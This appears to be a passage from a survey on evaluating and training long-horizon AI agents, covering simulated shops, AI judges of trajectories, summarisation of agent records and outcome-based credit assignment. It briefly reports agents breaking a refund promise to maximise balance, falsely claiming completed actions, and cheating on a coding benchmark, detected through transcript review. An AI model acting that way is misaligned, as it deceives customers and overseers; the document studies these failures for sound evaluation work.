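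Much of what the agent does during these breakdowns looks reasonable in a short excerpt. Stocking a machine on the delivery date is sensible, and so is complaining about a company that keeps charging for a closed account. A judge would need the delivery time and the rules of the simulation to see that the goods were still on their way and the account was still open. The researchers found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

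Later models did much better. In a revised version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026, beating the previous best of about $5,500. Andon Labs also read the transcripts and found that in one, the agent promised a customer a refund for a faulty product and then decided to keep the money. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The final balance accurately measures how much money the agent made, but it rises slightly each time the agent breaks a promise to pay a refund.

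Customers in a real shop behave less predictably than simulated customers. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

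The discounts show how decisions that look harmless can add up to a loss. Staff discounts are normal in shops, and a single conversation in which the agent gives an employee 25% off looks like good service. The loss built up because nearly all the customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again, so an excerpt containing only the announcement would wrongly suggest that the agent had learned from its mistake.

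In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which the shop mostly stopped losing money. By then the shop had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it replied. Anthropic considered the procedure especially important. But several things changed together, so the improvement in profit doesn't show how much each contributed.

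### The price of long tests

A time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR says that these should in theory take about a day, but that broken software, faulty tasks and the review of suspicious runs stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Agents can also be expensive to run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

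Timing people becomes expensive even faster. Timing four people on one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and 30 such tasks take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person, not counting failed attempts. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost $100,000, and argues that useful benchmarks will keep getting more expensive as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* nonetheless concluded that much longer tasks were necessary, because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

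Long tasks are expensive to run, so they are repeated only a few times. Six runs are enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but an agent with a 90% chance of success will pass all six 53% of the time, and an agent with a 99% chance will do so 94% of the time. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence of which of these two agents a user has. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Five simulated businesses give an even rougher estimate of how often an agent will ruin one, and a single shop in one office gives almost no information about that rate.

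More runs would make the average more precise but would not explain it. A low final balance could come from one disastrous order or from a year of slightly low prices, and each would need a different fix. The horizon residual can show where a shortfall arose, but only if testers have prepared checkpoints, and running a shop has no obvious stages at which to place them. Andon Labs discovered the unpaid refund by reading what the agent wrote during its record-scoring run.

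## Judging a complete trajectory

A judge who has the complete trajectory can compare every promise with what was delivered. But the judge still has to find the few steps that matter among hundreds and work out what they imply about the task. Recent tests suggest that AI judges often fail at one or the other, even when they have the full record.

### A pentagon in place of a triangle

In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models judge long recordings of computer work. Each step in a recording has a screenshot and an action, such as a click or typed text. The median recording has 121 steps and the longest has 358. People did the recorded work, so the test evaluates the AI models only as judges.

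To create failures that look like successes, annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions, then carried out and recorded both tasks. Swapping the two instructions makes both recordings failures, because each now shows competent, finished work that answers a slightly different request. After review, the benchmark had 1,373 combinations of an instruction and a recording, of which 523 were successes and 850 failures.

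In one of the failures, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangular accent. Partway through the 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon, then recolours it and exports the finished image as requested. Every step after the drawing looks right. The pentagon stays visible until the end, so a judge could reject the recording from the instruction and a few screenshots, but only by comparing the shape with the word "triangular".

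Without the instructions, one judging model, Qwen 3.6 27B, accepted 519 of 524 recordings, including all 273 failures. When the judge had the instruction but saw only the final screenshot of each recording, it did no better than chance.

To find the hardest cases, the researchers had three other models judge each combination eight times each. The hard set consists of the 528 combinations on which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 80.9% on the hard set and 92.6% on an easier set of 683.

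### Reading everything or searching

Lù and colleagues compared two ways of giving a judge the record. Some judges received all the screenshots and actions in a single request. Others received them as files, with tools for searching the list of actions and opening individual screenshots. These are the results on the hard set for three models that judged both ways:

| Judge | Method | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
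|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole record | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Search with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole record | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Search with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole record | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Search with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected fewer successes and accepted fewer failures, while Gemini's overall score hardly changed. Tools made Qwen worse, mainly because it rejected more successes. The judges also differed in which error they made more often. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 28% of the successes and accepted 10% of the failures, while Qwen with the whole record rejected 6% of the successes and accepted 38% of the failures.

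The comparison does not isolate the effect of searching. To fit a whole record into one request, the researchers shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, and for Gemini and Qwen they also combined four screenshots into each image. Qwen's score with tools also varied with the software that connected it to them, from 71.6% and 70.4% in two programs to 51.2% in a third.

A judge with tools doesn't look at most of the material it can access. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 opened about eight. In effect, such a judge selects its own excerpts, with the advantage that it has the instruction and can go back for more.

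Two of Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes show how the errors arise. In one recording, someone finishes a project update but posts it to a channel for the whole organisation, when the instruction called for a different channel. Opus accepted the recording because the requested work was there, but GPT-5.5 rejected it. In the other case, Opus rejected a recording because a copy of some code was in a default folder instead of the one named in the instruction, but reviewers considered the recording a success. The disagreement was about whether this possible problem should count.

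The benchmark contains only near misses. Agents also fail by crashing, repeating themselves or slowly drifting off the task, and a judge may find those failures easier or harder to recognise than near misses.

### Flagging a fault without detecting it

In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, each faulty run is a copy of a correct run with one change, so comparing the two shows whether a judge is responding to the fault. When the fault left the final reply unchanged, the judge that read only the request and the reply flagged the correct runs as often as the faulty ones, so it was not responding to the fault.

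Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean ones scores 1. A judge whose flags have nothing to do with the faults scores about 0, however many it flags. The results of the reply-only judge on three types of fault show the difference:

| Fault | Faulty runs flagged | Matching clean runs flagged | Δ |
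|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | 17 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 0 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 25 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 0.16 |
| Stops early and promises to get back to the customer | 50 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 0.66 |

The judge flagged 50% of the runs with invented promises and 34% of the clean runs, so Δ is 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16. Most of the 50% reflects the judge's tendency to flag correct replies rather than its ability to detect invented promises.

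The same habit explains why the flag rate for invisible faults varied so much between types. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed on a case that was too old, non-refundable or from the wrong customer. Faults that could occur only where a refund was due therefore seemed easier to detect. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but had a paired discrimination of about zero.

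The judge needed to see the steps, but the faults it reported also depended on the question it was asked. When Mohammadi gave the larger model every step and told it to check each one, it scored 1.00 on the invisible faults. When it was given every step but asked only whether the reply was right, it scored 0.69. It still flagged every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs with a repeated order lookup.

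Both models were small, with about 14 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ran on a single workstation. Stronger judges would probably get different scores, but any judge that sees only the request and the reply would still get zero for invisible faults.

The flag rates were sensitive to the software that ran the model. With the same model and questions but a newer version of that software, the reply-only judge flagged 20% to 26% of the invisible faults instead of 34% to 76%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

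The perfect score for checking each step should also be read with caution. The test had only 100 clean runs, so the judge's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted, but only six of the 13 that occurred when a model acted as the support agent in 60 cases. In the seven runs it missed, the agent's last message read as if the matter were settled.

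### Longer records

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that searched the web, used software tools or served customers. People labelled a step +1 if it helped, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was wrong. Twenty models then labelled the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first wrong step or that there was none.

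Every model did worse on the longest quarter of the runs. Agreement on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and accuracy in identifying the first mistake fell by 11 to 22. The runs are short compared with the recordings of computer work, averaging between eight and nine agent steps overall and 14 in the customer service tasks, which had the longest runs.

Length may not be the only cause of the decline. In three of the four task collections, failed runs were longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contained more runs with mistakes. The models also tended to label too many steps as correct. A judge that overlooks mistakes can still score perfectly on a flawless run, but it loses that advantage when most runs contain a mistake.

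Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Whether a search is useful often depends on what the agent later does with the results. The walk to the microwave in Liu and colleagues' hindsight tests likewise had to be judged by what the agent did afterwards.

In tests on long documents, Chen and colleagues found that judging models were not consistently less accurate on longer texts. They divided each of six collections into four groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judging models on each group. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one collection of research reports. In another collection of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. It did not fall for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer texts, and it followed no consistent pattern for medical reviews.

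This may be because the tasks require different kinds of reading. A judge can form an opinion of a writer's style from almost any page, and more pages give more evidence. To find the first mistake, the judge has to locate one particular place, and a longer record has more places to look. The results from agents and from documents can therefore both be right.

Judges can also overrate an answer because it is long. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general background, with a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. When judges compared two texts, some verdicts depended on which text came first. When the researchers swapped the order of pairs of creative texts, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory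 verdicts in 79% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%.

### Agreement with people step by step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, divided 305 desktop tasks into subgoals that an agent has to complete in order, about nine per task. In one task, the agent creates a spreadsheet, adds totals and a chart, and later puts the chart into a presentation. People answered four questions about each step of recorded runs, and AI judges answered the same questions. The table compares a second person with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best judge, using a score (macro-F1) that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases and has a maximum of 100:

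| Question about the step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible in this environment? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as reliable as a person at recognising which subgoal the agent was pursuing and when it was complete. A completed subgoal usually produces a visible result, such as a new chart in the spreadsheet. It is harder to tell whether a subgoal is impossible or the agent has not found the right method yet. For example, a missing menu option might be in a submenu the agent has not opened. Progress can also be ambiguous, such as when a step adds a feature to code but introduces a bug.

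More reasoning did not help the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognise impossible subgoals. People labelled the subgoal impossible at 15.3% of steps. The judge did so at 9.7% of steps with no reasoning and at 5.1% with the maximum amount.

Even giving the judge the whole run was difficult. Wang and colleagues first asked about each combination of step and subgoal separately. That took many requests and ignored the order of the subgoals, so they tried going through the steps in sequence while reminding the judge of its earlier answers. Finally, they put the whole run into one request, which could contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of this size, and the others returned errors.

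### The cost and consistency of human review

In Wang and colleagues' study, each annotator spent 5 to 20 hours per task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 hours. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge on all 305 tasks cost about $250, or less than a dollar per task. Each recording in the benchmark with the pentagon took 7.15 hours, with about four spent producing the instruction and the recording and three spent checking them, at roughly a minute and a half per step.

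Even this much checking did not settle reviewers' concerns about 327 (38%) of the 850 recordings Lù and colleagues began with, all of which people had made specifically to carry out an instruction. Reviewers excluded those 327 from the set of successes. The researchers did not measure how often independent reviewers agree, so nobody knows whether another reviewer would have reached the same judgement as Claude Opus 4.7 about the folder.

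Wang and colleagues had a reviewer label each run before seeing the annotator's labels, then measured agreement between the two using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.99 for the subgoal being pursued, 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for whether the subgoal was possible. People agreed least on the two questions that the AI judge did worst on, although they still agreed far more with each other than with the judge.

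Reviewers in Fan and colleagues' study agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77. Because the task was hard, the researchers had given them suggested labels from three AI models, which could have increased their agreement. A new group labelled 100 of the runs without the suggestions and matched the original reviewers' labels on 84% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and added little bias. The final human labels matched each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the reviewers did not just copy them.

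The best judge's 81.6% is close to the 84%, although the two figures come from different sets of runs. This suggests that some of the judge's apparent errors are steps on which people would also disagree.

### Using an imperfect judge as the standard

Because human review is so slow, developers often use an AI judge to score agents, and the judge's errors then become part of the score. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share s of its runs, and the judge accepts a share a of successes and rejects a share r of failures. The measured success rate is

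measured rate = a × s + (1 − r) × (1 − s)

With the error rates that Lù and colleagues found on their hard set, two judges with similar balanced accuracy would give the same agents very different scores:

| True success rate | Measured by GPT-5.5 with tools | Measured by Qwen 3.6 27B with the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 61% |
| 80% | 59% | 83% |

Both judges rank the two agents correctly, but they shrink the real gap of 40 points to about 25 and 22. Solving the formula for s recovers the true success rate, but only if the error rates are known and apply to the agent being tested. The judge will miss more failures from an agent whose failures look tidy than from one whose failures are obvious, so it could rank the worse agent higher.

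The direction of the errors matters even more when a developer uses the judge to choose training examples. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs and the developer keeps every run the judge accepts, 36% of the kept runs would be failures at GPT-5.5's error rates and 62% at Qwen's. GPT-5.5 would also reject more than a quarter of the successful runs.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues gave judges eight attempts at each of a set of research questions. The most common answer was right 49.1% of the time. The first attempt that DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning, considered successful was right 56.6% of the time, and also using its labels for individual steps raised this to 64.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%, because none of the eight attempts was correct on the remaining questions.

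Wang and colleagues ranked 14 models on their desktop tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It agreed with people on whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person, and they consider it an adequate substitute. But the ranking counts a task only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, so the judge's errors can accumulate across subgoals, as an agent's do. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine subgoals of a typical task right only 58% of the time, and a second person 67% of the time. The verdict on the whole task is probably right more often than that, because errors tend to cluster and many don't change the verdict. For example, if an agent misses two subgoals and the judge detects only one, the task is still correctly marked as failed.

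The top five models scored between 74.8% and 77.7%. With only 305 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about five points either way, and any errors by the judge would add to that, so the scores don't reliably rank these five models.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself fifth, behind four Claude models. Wang and colleagues take this as some reassurance that it does not favour itself, but a judge could score itself several points too high and still come fifth. To rule that out, people would have to label a sample of runs from each ranked model and check whether the judge is more lenient with its own runs.

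## Summarising trajectories for a judge

A judge who cannot read a whole record can read a *trajectory summary*, a shortened account of the run. The summariser, usually a language model, has to choose what to keep, often before knowing which details will matter. A judge who has only the summary cannot recover what was left out.

### Summarising books in layers

In 2021, a team at OpenAI wanted to train models on work too long for people to check, and chose book summaries as a test. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used versions of GPT-3 that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. Their method works in layers:

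1. A program cuts the book into short pieces.
2. The model summarises each piece, using its summaries of earlier pieces as background.
3. The program joins neighbouring summaries into one text, and the model summarises that text.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they did not need to read the book. At the higher layers, that text was a set of summaries. If a summary of chapter 2 left out the murder weapon, a person checking the next layer could not notice the omission.

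For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them out of seven. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors from every earlier stage carried over into them.

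Some errors came from missing context. Working from a single passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model wrote that a character was asked for her hand in marriage, when the chapter makes clear that she was asked to dance. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where a detail becomes important only later, and with themes built from many hints, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

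*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared layered merging with a *running summary*, which the model updates after each piece and shortens when it gets too long. GPT-4 summarised 100 new books both ways. Four proofreaders, working without the books, marked 840 confusing places in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common problem in both was an omission, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies. The running summaries contained more detail, which readers sometimes preferred.

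Someone who reads only a summary of a book can notice when a character appears without introduction, but not when the summary omits a character entirely. The fact that a summary reads smoothly is therefore weak evidence that it is complete.

### Updating a summary after each step

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, applied the running summary to agents that search for information. At each step, the agent proposes four possible next steps, a judging model scores them, and the agent takes the best one. The same model also maintains the summary:

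hₜ = LLM(q, hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

Here q is the user's question, hₜ₋₁ the previous summary, oₜ₋₁ the latest tool output (such as a web page), sₜ the agent's reasoning and aₜ its action. Older steps can affect the new summary only through hₜ₋₁, so a fact dropped from the summary cannot return unless the agent comes across it again.

A running summary saves the most tokens when the judge has to score every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the summary stays at 500. A judge who rereads the whole record before scoring each of 300 steps reads about 45 million tokens. With a running summary, the judge and the summariser each read 1,500 tokens per step, or 900,000 in total. If the judge only gives a single verdict at the end, the summariser would read 450,000 tokens, which is more than the 300,000 in the full record.

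Lee and colleagues trained the summariser to imitate summaries by a larger model. That training rewards the summariser for matching those summaries, even if they omit details that later turn out to matter.

### Shortening by fixed rules

A program can also shorten a record without rewriting it. In the system LiteTrajEval, described by Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, a language model first studies old records and proposes rules for recognising warnings and errors. For each new run, a program then follows a fixed procedure:

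1. It marks each step as normal, a warning or an error.
2. It converts bulky tool outputs to a compact format and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy.
3. If the record is still longer than 50,000 characters, it shortens the longest outputs, starting with normal steps and leaving errors until last. Within each output, it keeps the parts most relevant to the task and the step.

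The shortened record keeps the steps in order, and a judging model reads it in one request. Because the program selects text rather than writing it, it cannot invent events. But its rules may protect the wrong steps. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose from a larger order. The agent said this was possible, then cancelled the whole order. The cancellation worked, so no error message marked the step as important. The judging model found the mistake from the shortened record, but the rules alone flagged only 31% of the failed runs in this collection of retail tasks.

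Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which calls a model several times per run. With the same judging model, examining 73 failed runs cost $0.42 and took 31 minutes with LiteTrajEval, compared with $2.46 and about 4.4 hours with AgentRx. In the retail runs where each system detected a failure, LiteTrajEval came within three steps of 82% of the failures people had marked, compared with 59% for AgentRx. This does not show that shortening the records made the judge more accurate, because the systems also give the judge different instructions and the average retail record was only about 36,000 characters, well under the limit.

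### A detail from step 3

Suppose an agent is organising a company retreat for 80 people. At step 3, it opens a guest list that mentions one guest's severe sesame allergy. It spends the next few hundred steps on hotels, coaches and speakers. At step 300, it orders the same dinner for everyone, and every dish contains tahini, which is made from sesame. The judge needs to see both step 3 and step 300 to recognise the mistake.

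| Design | What happens to the allergy |
|---|---|
| Summaries of separate pieces, merged in layers | The model summarising the first piece has not seen the menu and may write only "opened a list of 80 guests". If it keeps the allergy, later merging can still remove it. |
| Running summary | The model faces the same choice at step 3, and the allergy then has to survive 297 updates. |
| Fixed rules | The row is neither an error nor a repetition. A long guest list is one of the first outputs the program shortens. |
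| Whole record with search | The row is still there, but the judge has to think of searching for "sesame" or "allergy". |

The more times a summary is rewritten, the more likely it is to lose a given detail. If the model summarises 10 steps at a time and then merges 10 summaries at a time, 300 steps become 30 summaries, then three, then one. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each of these three rounds reaches the final summary 73% of the time. In a running summary, a detail with a 99% chance of surviving each update survives 297 updates only 5% of the time. Real updates are not independent, though, because a model that recognises an allergy as a lasting restriction will probably keep copying it.

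Clear instructions make a summariser more likely to keep the details a judge needs. The user could tell it to copy every restriction on guests, dates and spending into a separate list, like the structured notes Wan and Chen used for long stories. But someone has to think of the right categories in advance.

If the run has finished, the summariser can read the end first. Once it has read about the tahini, it can go back through the record for reasons the menu might be wrong, though this takes a second reading. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the summariser gets related help from a correct fix for each software bug, which indicates which files and changes are relevant. The summariser therefore has to guess what will matter only if the run is still in progress or if it works through the record piece by piece.

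### Full records against summaries

Few published studies give the same judge both a full record and a summary and compare the results. Lee and colleagues come close. They varied what their judge saw and measured how often an agent guided by its scores answered correctly, averaged over three sets of questions:

| What the judge saw of earlier steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No judge | 36.0% |
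| Last step | 42.2% |
| Last two steps | 44.1% |
| Last four steps | 39.9% |
| Full history | 39.5% |
| Running summary | 47.2% |

The full history was less useful than the last two steps, so the extra text seems to have distracted the judge. The judge had only 4 billion parameters and had been trained on summaries. A large model might handle the full history better.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, found that most ways of compressing or indexing a record did worse than reading it in full. Their benchmark uses factual questions about agents' records, such as what made a later action possible, and each system has to process the record before it receives the questions. The model Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of the questions correctly when it read the full records, and between 12.3% and 46.1% when it used one of 15 existing memory and search systems.

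To find out where the information was lost, the researchers gave the model only the steps from a simple simulated world that contained the answer to each question. It answered 46% of the questions correctly. When they replaced those steps with the versions that four memory systems had stored, it answered 27% to 37% correctly. The systems did not have to search for the right steps, so compression had removed useful information.

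Zhao and colleagues' own system scored 57.2%, higher than the score with the full record. It stores events as a network of causes and effects, and can follow links or run a keyword search when its first lookup finds too little. Search does not guarantee a good verdict, as *AGENTHORIZON* showed by testing judges that could revisit screenshots and actions. Using a stronger model improved the score more than any of these systems did. GPT-5.2 answered 72.3% of questions correctly from the full records.

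The two studies need summaries that contain different information. A judge choosing the next search mainly needs to know what the agent has found and what is still missing, whereas answering a question about one particular state or action often requires a detail that a general summary is unlikely to include.

The form of the summary also matters. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had a judge choose the best of ten attempts at each desktop task. A single attempt by an agent using GPT-5 Mini succeeded 49.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 55.0% when the judge chose from short summaries of the attempts, and to 60.2% when it chose from step-by-step accounts of what each action changed.

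For screenshots, leaving some out can work better than shrinking them all. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 931 smartphone runs. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with up to 16 fairly clear screenshots per run and 86.6% with up to 192 blurred ones. But the clearer screenshots were evenly spaced, so this approach would miss a decisive screen that appears only between two of them.

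Another way to save money is to have a cheaper model read the full records. In Wang and colleagues' desktop tests for *OSWorld-Pro*, judging all of them with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $15.45, about a sixteenth of the cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's judgments of whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched people's in 91.2% of cases, about three percentage points below Sol's rate. At about five cents per record, a summary could save very little. There is even less need to summarise shorter records, such as those in *MCAIR* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini used about 5,000 tokens per run to judge full trajectories and about 1,200 to judge the final answer alone.

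### Tools for reading many records

Evaluators often have thousands of records and want to know what went wrong across all of them. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, helps them search and group agents' records. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and Docent turns the description into precise criteria, asking about anything ambiguous. A language model then looks for matches, and each match links to its place in the transcript, according to Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*. To explain a set of failures, Transluce's documentation recommends using Docent to identify the main problems in each record, group them into categories and divide those further. This resembles the layered summaries of books, except that the user can go back from a category to the records in it.

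Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Docent to examine GPT-4o's runs on InterCode, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks. They found that the agent had tried to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%, eliminating about 30% of the original failures. The first score had therefore partly reflected the missing packages.

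Records can also show that a score is too high. Transluce's *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* describes using Docent to find cheating on the software benchmark SWE-rebench in about 15 minutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses language models to check evaluation transcripts against a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 test runs and reports refusals and faulty use of tools. If a score counts a refusal as an ordinary failure, the model can look less capable than it is.

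### False claims and invented facts

An agent's record mixes what happened with what the agent wrote about it. If the agent writes "I saved the file" after a click that missed the button, a careless summariser may report that the file was saved, and the judge will then take the agent's mistake as fact.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues guard against this by having a model describe each action from screenshots taken before and after it. For clicks and other pointer actions, the first screenshot has a marker where the pointer will act, and the model also gets an enlarged view of that area after the action. The second screenshot is taken three seconds after the action to give slow pages time to load. Duan and colleagues tell their summariser to report only observable actions and edits, without inferring whether they were correct.

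Even an accurate summary can make a run look better than it was. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) studied summaries written for agents to use during their own runs. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 52 turns with these summaries, compared with 44 when the software just hid old tool outputs. The paper suggests that the summaries concealed signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agents to stop. The effect did not hold for Qwen3-32B, where hiding outputs lengthened the runs instead.

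Verbatim quotation prevents some errors, because a program can check that every quoted sentence appears in the record, though not that it is true. "Your flight has been booked" may be an exact quotation from an agent that booked nothing, so the summary should also show whether a quotation comes from the agent or from the booking system. A link to the step lets the judge check the claim. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' layered summaries from 2021, a person could trace an isolated fact down through the lower summaries to the original passage.

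Spot checks show how often these safeguards fail. If a reviewer compares 60 randomly chosen claims with the linked steps and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%. This check can't detect omissions, because the reviewer looks only at claims the summary contains. An evaluator can test for omissions by planting an important detail, such as the allergy, early in a record and checking whether it reaches the final summary.

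The reverse test checks whether a summariser invents events. To check its judge, *AgentVidBench* (2026) takes a genuine run and removes all the evidence for one milestone, including every later mention of it. An evaluator could give the same altered record to a summariser. If the summary still reports the milestone, the summariser has made it up.

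## Feedback from outcomes

A judge can also ignore the trajectory and look only at its outcome. For example, a program can run the tests on the finished code or check the database for the reservation. Such a check takes about as much work for a thousand steps as for ten, and it can be easier to define than a rating for each step. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes, where it is hard to say what each movement is worth but easy to see whether the clothes ended up folded.

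Evaluation only has to produce a score, but training also has to use that score to change what the agent does at each step, so it has to deal with credit assignment.

### The same credit for every step

Developers often train agents with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The software runs the agent several times on the same task, scores each run and compares the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

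advantage of a run = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes every step of a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful run has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed run −0.58. One failed run has 40 steps, and its only mistake is a command at step 3 that deletes a file the tests need. The other 39 steps get the same −0.58 as the mistake. If a successful run includes ten useless searches, each gets the same +1.73 as the repair. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

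The method can still work, because useful steps turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones. Over many groups, a useful step gets positive credit on average, while the credit for an irrelevant step roughly cancels out. But the number of runs needed rises steeply as each step matters less. It takes about 800 runs to reliably detect that a choice raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. If runs become ten times as long and the same choice matters a tenth as much, raising the chance from 49.5% to 50.5%, it takes about 80,000.

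Long tasks also produce more groups in which every run fails. All the scores then equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. If any mistake fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about half of its 69-step tasks, and 99% of its groups of eight runs contain both successes and failures. On 460-step tasks, it succeeds about 1% of the time, and 92% of its groups contain only failures.

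Agents' runs are often long enough for this to matter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a setup for software tasks in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### Early comparisons with process feedback

The alternative is *process feedback*, which rates individual steps. Researchers first compared the two in detail on mathematics problems, where a step is a line of reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model on school word problems in several ways. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step:

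| What the model learned from | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its final answers were right | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions and human labels for steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without any feedback on steps, the final answers were almost as good, but the reasoning behind them was worse. The figures for wrong steps are rough because people disagreed about what counted as an error. One of these figures, 12.4%, would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

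The middle row is surprising because that reward model's scores matched human labels for steps more closely than they matched the final results, even though it was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their set of problems.

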